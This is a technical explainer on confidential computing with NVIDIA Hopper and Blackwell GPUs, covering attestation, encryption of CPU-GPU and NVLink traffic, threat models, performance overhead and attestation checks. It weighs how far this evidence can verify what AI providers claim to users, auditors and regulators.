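# Confidential computing on NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as a tool for verifying claims about AI providers

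## Confidential computing and the claims it might verify

Confidential computing lets a program run on a machine whose operator cannot read the program's data or alter its code, and it lets an outsider obtain signed evidence of which program is running. It relies on processor features that Intel and AMD build into server CPUs and that NVIDIA builds into Hopper and Blackwell, two generations of the data-centre GPUs that companies use to train and run large AI models. Cloud companies sell the technology to customers who want to rent a machine without having to trust its owner. Researchers in AI governance have proposed that an AI provider might use the same kind of evidence to show a customer, an auditor or a foreign government which model it runs, what it does with people's data, or what it does not do with its chips.

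### Why data is exposed while a machine works on it

Suppose a woman types her blood test results into a chat service and asks what they mean. Her phone encrypts the message before sending it, so nobody on the network can read it. If the service stores the conversation, it can encrypt the disk. But the AI model has to work on the results themselves, so the server decrypts the message into its memory, where it stays in plain text while the model composes an answer.

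*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), written for the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of chip makers, cloud companies and software developers, calls these three states data in transit, data at rest and data in use. Encrypting the first two is routine. Data in use is harder to protect because it must be decrypted before ordinary software can compute on it. On a normal server, that leaves it readable by the host operating system, the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) and any administrator with full rights over either. The consortium's introductory white paper (2022) cites the breach at the American retailer Target, where malware collected data from memory. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Confidential computing* adds that the problem grew as organisations moved their processing out of their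 own data centres and so lost direct control of it.

### From a sealed environment to signed evidence

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor or machine that offers some assurance that outsiders, including the machine's owner, cannot view or change the data inside it or change the code. If the chat service runs in a TEE, an administrator cannot read the blood test or swap the server program for one that keeps copies. For an AI model, the TEE usually spans a CPU running a confidential virtual machine (one whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host) and a GPU in confidential-computing (CC) mode.

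Isolation alone is of little use to the woman, because she cannot tell from her phone whether she is connected to a TEE or what is running in it. She needs evidence of both, which relies on two standard cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which is commonly 256 or 384 bits long. Changing one character of the file produces a very different hash, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. A phone that holds the hash of the chat service's server program can therefore identify that program without storing a copy of it.

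The other is the digital signature, which uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly that message. In a hardware TEE, the private key stays inside the chip, and the chip maker issues a certificate for the public key. A valid signature is then evidence that the message came from a genuine chip.

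When the server starts, its hardware and firmware hash important pieces of software and configuration as they load, and record the results. Each recorded hash is a measurement. Attestation is the procedure that delivers the measurements, signed, to someone far away. In the consortium's version, applied to the blood test, it runs as follows:

1. The phone opens a secure connection to the server.
2. The phone generates a challenge, typically a random number, and sends it.
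3. The server passes the challenge to its trusted hardware and requests evidence of the machine's state.
4. The hardware collects the measurements and signs them together with the challenge.
5. The server returns the signed evidence.
6. The phone checks the signature, compares the measurements with reference values (the hashes of software known to be good) and confirms that the evidence contains its own challenge.

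The challenge prevents the server from replaying an old report from when it ran trustworthy software. If every check passes, the phone sends the blood test. Owners of valuable AI models use the same procedure to protect them. They ship the model encrypted and give the decryption key only to a machine that has passed attestation, which is known as key release.

Attestation evidence describes the machine only at the moment the hardware produced it, and it identifies the code without showing that the code deserves trust. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?*, by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, is devoted to this second limitation. If the hash matches, a user's phone can confirm that the server loaded version 4.2 of the chat program, for example, but somebody has to read the program to find out whether it writes the user's blood test to a log file.

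### Who has to trust whom

The example involves five parties. The chip makers are NVIDIA for the GPU and Intel or AMD for the CPU. The operator controls the machines and is often a cloud company. The provider offers the chat service under its own name. It may license the model from another developer, and if it runs its own data centres, it is also the operator. The woman is the user. The verifier checks the evidence. Here the verifier is her phone, but in other cases it might be an auditor, a regulator or a treaty body.

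| Party | Must trust without confidential computing | Must trust with it |
|---|---|---|
| User | The operator's staff and software, the provider, the chip makers | The chip makers, and whoever wrote or reviewed the code in the TEE |
| Provider on rented machines | The operator not to copy the model or tamper with the service | The chip makers and its own code |
| Operator | Its customers not to attack the host machine | The same customers, whose work it can no longer inspect |
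| Outside verifier | The provider's word and the records it chooses to hand over | The chip makers, the reference values, and somebody's reading of the code |

Users gain a lot from confidential computing, and so do providers that run on rented machines. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, the customer of an ordinary cloud trusts the hardware, the firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor and the system that assigns work to machines. With a TEE, the customer should have to trust only the hardware and the protected application. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* presents the commercial case as a three-way deadlock in which the model's owner fears that the operator will steal it, the operator fears that a customer's workload is malicious, and the data's owner fears both of the others. However, if the provider wrote the app that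 does the checking on the user's phone, the user is trusting the provider again unless someone independent examines the app.

The chip makers are the one party that the user, the provider and the outside verifier must all still trust. They make the keys and certificates on which every later check depends, and outsiders cannot directly confirm that they did so honestly or well. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) set out to reconstruct how NVIDIA's implementation works and found it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. This may not trouble a bank that already buys NVIDIA's chips, but it probably will trouble a Chinese inspector who has to rely on an American company's signature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, lists untrusted supply chains among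 the unsolved problems of any scheme that relies on the AI chips themselves.

Some techniques don't require trust in the chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical demonstration that a computation was correct, which anyone can check regardless of the hardware that ran it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) rates TEEs as fast but dependent on the vendor, and treats the computation needed to produce proofs as the main obstacle to using them. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on data that stays encrypted, hides the blood test from everyone, but it is slow, and in its usual form it doesn't show that the server performed the right calculation. The main advantage of confidential computing is speed. It can run a large model with tolerable overhead, but the verifier has to trust the chip maker.

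### The customer's tool in the regulator's hands

Microsoft's *What is confidential computing?* describes the purpose from a cloud company's side as reducing or removing the ability of the cloud operator, among others, to access a customer's code and data. For example, a bank that rents a GPU for confidential computing knows which hash to expect because it chose the program. It worries about only one party, the operator, and it has leverage because it can withhold its data if attestation fails.

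A regulator checking an AI provider is in nearly the opposite position from that of a cloud customer. The provider chose the code and made the claim in doubt, and a large provider may own the building that houses the machines. Baker and colleagues note in a footnote that most cloud customers use confidential computing to hide their work from the cloud company, whereas verification uses it to let parties who distrust one another share secrets for one agreed purpose. Each party can read the program beforehand, then encrypts its material so that only that program on particular hardware can open it. The hardware runs the program, and a signature ties the result to it.

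The regulator can conclude less from attestation than the bank can, because the bank knows its own code and the regulator has only a hash. The regulator needs someone to connect that hash to source code and then to understand the source code. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) argues that attestation is enough only for a user who personally built and installed the whole software stack, on hardware that is correct and open to review. By that standard, the woman with the blood test is closer to the regulator than to the bank, because she did not write the chat program either.

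Physical access also matters more. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims to make attacks by a machine's owner economically or logically unviable, but it concedes that states may weigh the cost differently, and it leaves sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. Those limits are reasonable when the owner is a cloud company with a reputation to protect and little interest in one bank's files, but they are more worrying when the owner is the party under suspicion and has months of unsupervised access to the hardware.

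Whoever controls the machine can leave CC mode off. The bank would notice at once, because attestation would fail, and it would send no data. A regulator has no data to withhold, so it needs a law, contract or treaty that obliges the provider to attest, and a way to detect machines that do not. Baker and colleagues therefore count disabling an optional security feature as a form of tampering that a verification scheme would have to expose.

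The bank pays for secrecy, whereas the regulator mainly wants integrity, meaning assurance that the stated program produced the stated result. The regulator needs secrecy chiefly because no provider would otherwise allow a rival government's test to run on its model. But a TEE that hides a workload from the operator also hides it from an inspector. The inspector sees only the agreed program's output, so what the inspector can verify depends largely on the choice of program.

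### Four claims a provider might want to prove

A customer who pays for a large model wants to know that a smaller one is not answering instead. Providers have an incentive to make the switch, since the smaller model costs less to run and also produces fluent text. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that it is not uncommon for organisations to claim to run one program while others suspect them of running a different one. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists lying about the deployed model among the attacks that rules on inference must withstand. Regulators also need to know which model is running, because a rule that allows wide release of a powerful model only after safety tests protects people only if the deployed model is the one that passed.

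How a provider handles user data matters to the woman with the blood test, and also to a hospital or law firm that sends other people's secrets to an AI service. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues discuss a chat service much like hers. Its users worry that someone will store and misuse their conversations. A privacy regulator wants the service to process conversations for their stated purpose and then not retain or reuse them. The provider wants to be able to promise this and be believed. Testing from outside is of little help. A customer can probe a model with questions and compare the answers, but a server that secretly forwards each message to a third party returns the same answers as one that does not.

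Auditors and regulators want proof of how a provider tested or trained its model. For testing, the provider will not hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model and hold much of its commercial value. The auditor does not want to reveal the test questions, because a provider that knew them could prepare the model to pass. To protect both, *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the test inside a TEE, but acknowledges that the result still depends on the hardware maker. For training, the EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds, however, that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical check.

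The last claim is that a provider or country is not doing anything forbidden on any of its chips, such as training a model larger than an agreement allows. Governments would want this verified before they restrained themselves, since a state that stops alone may fall behind. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) quotes US Vice President Vance, who, when asked about pausing dangerous AI development, said he did not know, because China might not pause. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) assumes that such agreements require an outside observer to confirm that an operator runs no prohibited workloads.

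A provider can support a claim about the model it serves with attestation from the machines that serve it. Attestation is poorly suited to a claim of absence, which covers every machine, because reports from some chips reveal nothing about chips that send none. Baker and colleagues therefore separate the task of accounting for all computing in known data centres from the task of establishing that nobody has a hidden one. Attested chips could help with the accounting if all of them had to report, but attestation alone provides no evidence about an undeclared data centre.

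## What Hopper and Blackwell protect, and choosing a configuration

Once the woman's phone has checked the attestation evidence, it sends her blood test results to a confidential virtual machine on the provider's server. But the model runs on a GPU, a separate device that exchanges data with the CPU over a PCIe link, and the CPU's memory encryption doesn't cover the link or the GPU. NVIDIA's CC mode is meant to protect both. How well it protects them depends partly on which GPUs the provider uses and how many have to work together.

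### From the virtual machine to the GPU and back

A GPU normally fetches data from main memory by itself. A confidential virtual machine blocks every device from its private memory, because the host controls the devices and could attach a hostile one. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe NVIDIA's way round this, the bounce buffer. It is a stretch of ordinary memory that the virtual machine and the GPU can both reach. The host can reach it too, so both sides encrypt the data they put there. The woman's prompt travels as follows:

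1. The virtual machine receives the phone's message, decrypts it and turns the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments on which a language model works.
2. NVIDIA's driver software in the virtual machine encrypts the tokens again, under a key it shares with the GPU, and puts them in the bounce buffer.
3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the encrypted tokens over PCIe, decrypts them, checks that nobody has altered them and writes them to the GPU's protected memory.
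4. The GPU runs the model and produces the next token of the answer.
5. A copy engine encrypts that token and puts it in a bounce buffer, where the driver collects and decrypts it. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the answer is complete.
6. The virtual machine encrypts the answer for the phone and sends it.

The model's weights take the same route when the service starts and then stay on the GPU, so a single request sends little data across the link.

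The protected memory in step 3, which NVIDIA calls the compute protected region, takes up most of the GPU's memory. The host cannot read it over PCIe. According to Gu and colleagues, once a processor on the GPU has accessed the protected region, the hardware stops that processor from accessing any memory outside the region. A program on the GPU therefore cannot write the blood test directly to memory the host can read.

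**Encryption and replay.** The cipher in steps 2, 3 and 5 is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. It takes a key *K*, a 96-bit number *n* called the initialization vector, and a message *m*, and produces a ciphertext *c* and an authentication tag *t*:

(*c*, *t*) = Encrypt(*K*, *n*, *m*)

The receiver recomputes the tag with its own copy of *K* and rejects the message if the tags differ, so the host cannot alter a message unnoticed. Both sides also keep their own count of *n* and increase it after every message, so the same prompt sent twice produces two unrelated ciphertexts. The count also prevents replay attacks. If the host records message 41 and resends it when the GPU's count is at 58, the GPU computes the tag with *n* = 58, finds a mismatch and rejects the message.

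This only works if the two sides never use the same *n* twice with one key, so they have to replace the key before the numbers run out. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's software replaces keys automatically. But in release notes published the same month, August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) lists key replacement as unsupported on Blackwell and on groups of eight Hopper GPUs. If an application on such a Hopper group runs out of numbers, it crashes, and the only remedy is to restart the virtual machine.

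When the virtual machine starts, the driver and the GPU's firmware agree on keys using a Diffie-Hellman exchange under an industry protocol called SPDM. In the textbook form of this exchange, both sides know a large prime *p* and a number *g*. The driver picks a secret *a* and sends *g^a* mod *p*. The GPU picks a secret *b* and sends *g^b* mod *p*. Each can then compute *g^(ab)* mod *p*, but a host that sees both messages cannot feasibly do so. The exchange alone does not prove that a real GPU is at the other end, so the driver accepts no user programs until attestation succeeds.

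Both sides derive all their working keys from this shared secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 of them on an H100, the main Hopper GPU. Most belong to the copy engines, which use a different key for each direction of transfer and separate keys for ordinary programs and the operating system's kernel.

**Restricting access to control registers.** On an ordinary server, an administrator can inspect and reconfigure a GPU through its control registers, small storage locations that the CPU can access over PCIe. CC mode hides nearly all of them. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading the whole 16-megabyte register area of an H100 in about 4.2 million four-byte reads. With CC mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and 1,042 locations (0.02%) still returned something else. NVIDIA has not published what those locations do.

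CC mode also closes the hardware debugging port and limits the server's remote-management controller to basic information about the card's health. It disables the GPU's performance counters because an observer could use them to infer what a program is doing. A developer variant of CC mode leaves the counters on, but a GPU running it fails attestation.

When a program frees GPU memory, the driver sends a signed command to overwrite it. When the virtual machine shuts down or someone resets the GPU, the GPU deletes the session keys and wipes its memory before the host can access that memory again. The next customer to rent the machine should find no trace of the blood test.

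### The security engines, and what outsiders had to infer

Several small processors inside the GPU carry out these tasks. This is how Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM Research and Ohio State University, describe them on Hopper:

| Engine | Job in CC mode |
|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts early, and checks NVIDIA's signature on the GSP's firmware before letting it run |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU, agrees on the shared secret with the driver and receives the driver's management commands |
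| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Sets up the protected region, produces the attestation report, checks signed commands and wipes memory |
| Copy engines | Move data in and out of the protected region, encrypting it on the way out and decrypting and checking it on the way in |

NVIDIA shows these engines in diagrams in its public documents but says little about them. The researchers had to work out what each engine does by adding monitoring code to the open-source parts of the driver, intercepting calls from the closed parts and comparing what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. In a 2023 talk, NVIDIA said the FSP switches on CC mode and performs attestation, but its patents assign both jobs to SEC2. Gu and colleagues consider the difference irrelevant to security, since both engines lie inside the trusted boundary. That seems right for attacks from outside the chip, but a government that wanted to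 review the code behind the attestation report would still need to know which processor runs it.

The order in which the engines start is also partly hidden. An NVIDIA engineer wrote on the company's forum that the GSP starts SEC2, but the driver's code suggests that on Blackwell SEC2 can also start the GSP.

The part of the system that carries the prompt is the least visible, because CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, handles most of the transfer in closed-source code. Gu and colleagues intercepted the encryption library that CUDA uses and could see which keys it requested, but they could not follow the data. They call their account of how CUDA protects the data "reasoned speculation".

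A later experiment supports part of that account. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) copied 8.25 GiB from a GPU to a confidential virtual machine and monitored the same library, which decrypted 8.44 GiB in 17,505 calls. Bulk data from the GPU therefore seems to cross the link encrypted. However, Gu and colleagues found some control information, though no prompts, unprotected in shared memory.

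### What NVIDIA's threat model covers

A threat model states which attacks a product is supposed to withstand. Nertney and Mandakolathur put five kinds in scope:

- **Software attacks.** The host's operating system, its hypervisor or another customer tries to read or change the protected data.
- **Basic physical attacks.** Someone attaches a probe to the PCIe link or to the CPU's memory bus and records the traffic.
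- **Software rollback.** The host loads an old, signed version of the firmware that has a known flaw.
- **Cryptographic attacks.** Someone tries to break the encryption itself.
- **Data rollback and replay.** The host substitutes old data for new, as in the example of message 41.

They exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service. The white paper doesn't define "sophisticated", but Gu and colleagues give the example of cutting open the chip package to probe its internal connections or memory. They describe this as technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

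The exclusion of denial of service matters to a regulator because a provider that dislikes the result of an agreed test could stop the test halfway and blame a fault. The host can disconnect the GPU, cut its power or block the network at any time, and CC mode neither prevents this nor shows whether it was deliberate. The regulator would therefore need rules for what happens when a report is missing.

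NVIDIA's protections also depend on the CPU's protections. The confidential virtual machine contains the plaintext before and after the GPU processes it, and it can configure the GPU. Anyone who breaks into the virtual machine can read that plaintext without attacking the GPU. The trusted computing base therefore includes the software in the virtual machine, Intel's or AMD's hardware and firmware, and NVIDIA's hardware and firmware.

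### Whether Blackwell encrypts its own memory

Data-centre GPUs keep the model in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. An attacker who opened the package would find the data unencrypted unless the GPU encrypts it there. Published accounts disagree on whether it does. Asad and Grunseid write that Intel's and NVIDIA's technologies together keep data encrypted on the CPU, on the links and "in GPU memory". But they were measuring speed, took the security guarantees as given and cite no test of GPU memory encryption.

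NVIDIA's own documents do not support the claim for the B200, the Blackwell GPU that Asad and Grunseid used. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that the GPU encrypts everything that enters or leaves it. They describe the GPU's memory as protected, but they never say that it holds encrypted data. One sentence, in a passage about whether the hypervisor can reach the keys, mentions keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but this could equally refer to the keys for transfers between the two memories.

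The August 2025 release notes are better evidence that the B200 does not encrypt its memory. For the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU whose memory chips sit outside the processor package, NVIDIA states that the GPU encrypts its traffic with that memory. The B200 entry is otherwise almost identical but has no such statement, and NVIDIA would have had good reason to include one if the B200 encrypted its memory.

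Gu and colleagues state explicitly that on Hopper, code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while the GPU works on them. The safest reading is that the B200 works the same way, blocking the host's access to its memory and relying on the package to keep out anyone with a probe. This is an inference from what NVIDIA leaves out, and a statement from the company could overturn it. Until then, a verifier should assume that the HBM holds the blood test and the model's weights in plaintext.

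### Which configurations are shipping

Confidential computing has worked on more than one NVIDIA GPU at a time since August 2025 at the latest for Hopper, and since June 2026 at the latest for Blackwell. Papers on AI governance still describe it as limited to a single GPU, which was true of the first releases in 2023 and early 2024.

| Configuration | What the hardware or driver encrypts | GPUs per virtual machine | Status in October 2026 |
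|---|---|---|---|
| One Hopper GPU (H100, H200) | CPU–GPU traffic, through bounce buffers | 1 | Shipping |
| Hopper in Protected PCIe mode | CPU–GPU traffic; links between GPUs stay in plain form | 8 | Shipping |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | CPU–GPU traffic and links between GPUs | Up to 8 | Shipping |
| Direct encrypted PCIe (TDISP/IDE) with Blackwell | CPU–GPU traffic, without bounce buffers | Up to 8 | Announced; not in the driver releases tested by June 2026 |
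| Rubin NVL72 | All links within the rack, according to NVIDIA | 72 | Announced; no independent tests found |

**Hopper with eight GPUs.** A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so providers split it across several, which exchange partial results over fast NVIDIA connections called NVLink. For servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs, NVIDIA offers Protected PCIe mode, which assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one virtual machine. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. NVIDIA announced the mode's general availability starting with version 570 of its driver. The August 2025 release notes list it as supported, and NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for a newer package for running AI workloads in confidential containers also include it.

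The mode protects PCIe but leaves NVLink unencrypted, which NVIDIA chose for speed. In a common way of splitting a model, the GPUs exchange intermediate results at every layer for every token. Someone who tapped the links or the switches could collect data derived from the woman's prompt. A bank that rents from a cloud company can probably accept that risk, but the mode is a poor choice for a treaty inspection.

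**Blackwell with eight GPUs.** Blackwell has hardware for encrypting NVLink, but the software arrived later than the documents that describe it. The August 2025 white paper describes a mode with up to eight Blackwell GPUs and encrypted links, while the release notes from the same month allow only one GPU per virtual machine and call this limit temporary. A user later reported in an NVIDIA forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight B200s worked with full link encryption on driver version 590. Asad and Grunseid ran the same configuration on version 595, and in 2026 NVIDIA stated that both the B200 and the B300 support it.

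**Direct encrypted PCIe.** TDISP is a standard that lets a confidential virtual machine admit a device to its private memory after checking the device's identity. IDE, a companion standard, encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. Together they would remove the bounce buffer and the copying it requires. This requires support from the CPU, the GPU, the driver and any PCIe switch between them. Nertney and Mandakolathur's description of direct encrypted PCIe as a future feature is more accurate than their description of it elsewhere as an available alternative. Gu and colleagues report that driver 590 still supported only bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and that the first pieces of support for the direct method reached the Linux kernel in version 6.19, in February 2026. Asad and Grunseid used a newer driver and still found the direct method unavailable on their system.

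**Rubin.** NVIDIA has announced that its next generation, the Rubin NVL72, will extend confidential computing across a rack of 72 GPUs. This would matter for the largest models, which need more than eight GPUs. Blackwell customers had their GPUs well before they could use the encrypted links between them, and the same could happen with Rubin. A verifier should therefore wait until a driver release lists the 72-GPU mode and someone outside NVIDIA has tested it before writing it into an agreement.

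Work can span several servers today, but CC mode prevents network cards from reading GPU memory directly, as they usually would. Data has to pass through the CPU's memory and the bounce buffers at both ends instead. The overhead this adds, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure, is one reason why training claims about the largest models are harder to support than claims about a chat service.

The best choice for many services is a single GPU, because there are no links between GPUs to protect. One GPU can run a large model. Asad and Grunseid ran one with 120 billion parameters on a single B200 by storing each parameter in about four bits. A model with 397 billion parameters at eight bits needs about 397 GB for its weights, which is more than two B200s can hold, so it has to be split across several GPUs. For a model of that size, Blackwell with encrypted links is better if the operator might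 have something to hide. Eight Hopper GPUs in Protected PCIe mode are adequate if someone the verifier trusts controls access to the building.

### What it costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid found that CC mode barely slows the GPU's computation and does not increase its power use. The delay comes from communication, and they trace it to two causes.

The first is the extra time it takes to give the GPU instructions. To produce one token, the CPU may have to launch nearly 200 small programs on the GPU. On a B200, each launch took 3.45 microseconds with CC mode off and 15.7 with it on. Asad and Grunseid checked whether this explained the slowdown in a real service by running Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on vLLM, a widely used serving program, with eight requests at a time. Each step took 4.51 milliseconds with CC mode off and 6.79 with it on. At about 12 extra microseconds per launch, the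 difference of 2.28 milliseconds corresponds to about 185 launches, which matches the number the software was making.

A provider can avoid most of this slowdown. A CUDA graph bundles many launches into one, and in an artificial test, running the whole step as a single graph cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Ordinary serving software copies the token back in step 5 while the GPU works on the next one. In CC mode the GPU has to wait, unless the provider installs a patch that moves the copying to a separate worker.

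The second cause is NVLink encryption, which software cannot remove. According to the forum thread's reply to a question about Blackwell's links, encryption would run at or near full speed. Asad and Grunseid measured 11 to 18% less bandwidth for direct copies between B200s. For a typical group operation, in which all the GPUs combine their results, they report a loss of about 10%, though their figures (185 GB/s falling to 156) imply about 16%.

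These are the results for complete models. All rows except the last come from Asad and Grunseid's server with Intel CPUs and B200s.

| GPUs | Model and software | Requests at a time | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, 16-bit, unpatched | 16–64 | 34–39% |
| 1 B200 | Nemotron-3-Super-120B, 4-bit, unpatched | 16–64 | 1.7–2.8% |
| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, 4-bit, patched | 1–32 | Under 1% |
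| 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 4-bit, patched | 32 | 1.5% |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 4-bit, patched | 32 | 2.8–3.6% |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched, short answers of 256 tokens | 32 | 14.4% |
| B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 8-bit, patched (NVIDIA's test) | 4–256 | 1.0–7.5% |

Nemotron doesn't have the large slowdown, even without a patch, because its design already makes the GPU wait between steps, so CC mode adds little further delay. The slowdown is greater for the short answers because the GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt, and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens.

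Small differences in the table mean little, because results for the same setting vary between measurements. Asad and Grunseid measured the eight-GPU MiniMax setting with 2,048-token answers several times. Single runs gave losses of 4.8% and 1.1%, and two sets of five repeats gave 3.6% and 2.8%. They work at Confidential.ai, which appears to have a commercial interest in the technology, but they publish results for unfavourable settings as well as favourable ones.

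NVIDIA also has a commercial interest, and its figures are somewhat worse than Asad and Grunseid's headline figure of 1 to 3%. With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, the B300 server lost 2.0% at 4 simultaneous requests and 7.5% at 128. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, it never lost more than 3.6%. In the baseline run, NVIDIA switched off one of the serving program's options for faster communication between GPUs, so a provider that normally uses that option might lose more.

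Confidential computing slows training more than it slows serving a well-configured model. On eight B200s, it lengthened each training step of a 41-billion-parameter model from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or about 13%, when numbers were stored in 16 bits. The step took 24% longer when most numbers were stored in 8 bits. The encrypted traffic between the GPUs accounts for the whole slowdown.

None of this applies directly to Hopper. Its eight-GPU mode leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted, which avoids the overhead of encryption, but its early software had other problems. In August 2025, NVIDIA warned that one version of its communication library could slow applications in Protected PCIe mode by up to 10%, and told customers to install the next version. Whether an old performance figure for Hopper still applies therefore depends on the mode and software it describes.

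### What the overhead adds to a bill

If CC mode reduces throughput by a fraction *x*, the same hardware rent buys fewer tokens, and the cost of each token rises by *x*/(1 − *x*). The two figures are nearly equal for small losses, but a loss of 38.9%, the worst case in the table, raises the cost per token by 64%.

In this example, a provider serves MiniMax-M2.7 and pays $4 per GPU-hour, a placeholder for the market price. The throughput figures are from Asad and Grunseid, for 32 simultaneous requests with 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token answers. The eight-GPU figures come from the session with the larger loss.

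| Deployment | Output tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B200s, CC mode off | 2,586 | $3.44 |
| 8 B200s, CC mode on | 2,493 | $3.57 |
| 4 B200s, CC mode off | 2,458 | $1.81 |
| 4 B200s, CC mode on | 2,420 | $1.84 |

On eight GPUs, CC mode adds 13 cents, or 3.7%, to the cost of a million tokens. For a 500-token answer to the woman's question, it adds less than a hundredth of a cent. A provider that runs the server all year pays about $280,000 in rent and would need roughly $10,500 of extra capacity to make up the lost throughput. Moving from eight GPUs to four saves far more than CC mode costs, because this model gains little speed from the other four at this load.

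The calculation leaves out startup time and some expenses. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long it takes to complete attestation and start the virtual machine. Loading a model also takes longer in CC mode. They measured transfer speeds of 3.5 to 10 GB/s from the CPU to the GPU, against about 52 GB/s without CC mode, so 120 GB of weights would take 12 to 34 seconds to transfer instead of 2 or 3. This delay hardly matters for a service that runs for weeks, but it could for one that starts and stops servers as demand changes. Providers also need engineers to keep the patches current, and cloud companies may charge more for confidential machines. Still, a large provider that runs recent software on Blackwell would find it hard to argue that the loss of speed alone makes attested service unaffordable.

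## Checking the attestation evidence

Most providers could afford to run their service in CC mode, but the woman with the blood test needs evidence that her provider does. A server with an NVIDIA GPU produces two sets of evidence, one from the CPU that depends on Intel's or AMD's keys and one from the GPU that depends on NVIDIA's. Her phone has to check both sets, confirm that they describe the same machine, and confirm that its own encrypted connection ends inside that machine.

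### The checks in order

The table gives the procedure for an Intel CPU with TDX. AMD's version has the same general parts. The phone sends the blood test only if all seven checks pass.

| Check | What a pass shows | What a failure looks like | Whom the verifier trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Send a fresh random number (a nonce) | The hardware produced the evidence after the request | The report contains a different number | Nobody but itself |
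| 2. Obtain the CPU's signed evidence and the GPU's report | A genuine Intel CPU is running a confidential virtual machine | A missing report or an invalid signature | Intel |
| 3. Follow the GPU's five certificates to NVIDIA's root | A key that NVIDIA certified signed the GPU's report | More or fewer than five certificates, or an invalid signature | NVIDIA, to have kept its keys safe |
| 4. Check revocation | NVIDIA has not withdrawn any of the certificates | A status of "revoked" or "unknown", or no reply | NVIDIA, to notice leaked keys and act |
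| 5. Compare the GPU's measurements with the reference values | The GPU's firmware and settings match a version NVIDIA published | One or more hashes differ | NVIDIA, to have written sound firmware |
| 6. Check that CC mode is on and debugging is off | The host cannot read the data through debugging tools | Debugging "enabled", or a GPU in developer mode | Partly the software in the virtual machine |
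| 7. Check the virtual machine's own measurements | The machine started with the software the verifier expected | A hash that is not on the verifier's list | Whoever reviewed that software |

NVIDIA's tools require a 32-byte nonce. If the nonce in the report doesn't match the one sent, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends repeating the check and contacting the company if the problem persists. This is good advice for a customer debugging a rented server, but a regulator must also consider that the operator may have replayed an old report.

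**The CPU's evidence.** The virtual machine gets a report from the CPU that only software on the same machine can check. The quoting enclave, a small Intel program outside the virtual machine, signs the report to produce a quote, which an outsider can check against Intel's root certificate. The quote contains hashes of Intel's TDX software and of what the virtual machine loaded. It also has a 64-byte field that the virtual machine fills in, typically with the nonce and a hash of a public key.

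CENSUS, a Greek security company, warns in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) that Intel can derive the private key that certifies each CPU's signing key. Intel could therefore re-sign an altered quote without breaking the certificate chain. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but a verifier who sees Intel as a possible adversary cannot rule it out.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. Gu and colleagues traced the chain of five certificates that connects an H100's report to NVIDIA. The GPU supplies two of them. One, the attestation certificate, contains the public key for checking the report, and the GPU signs this certificate with an identity key that NVIDIA burned into the chip during manufacture. The other, the device identity certificate, confirms that the identity key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

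The driver supplies the other three, which NVIDIA calls the provisioner, model and root certificates. The verifier discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses its own, because a compromised driver could supply a forged one. Anyone who extracts a genuine signing key, as researchers did from Intel CPUs in the TEE.fail attack, can sign false evidence that still has a valid certificate chain.

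**Revocation.** The verifier checks with NVIDIA's online status service whether each certificate has been revoked. It sends a nonce here too, so that nobody can replay an old "good" answer. In a sample result for Blackwell GPUs published by Intel (2026), the certificates behind the GPU's report expire on the last day of the year 9999, so revocation is the only practical way to withdraw trust from a GPU whose key has leaked. NVIDIA advises users to stop using a device with a revoked certificate.

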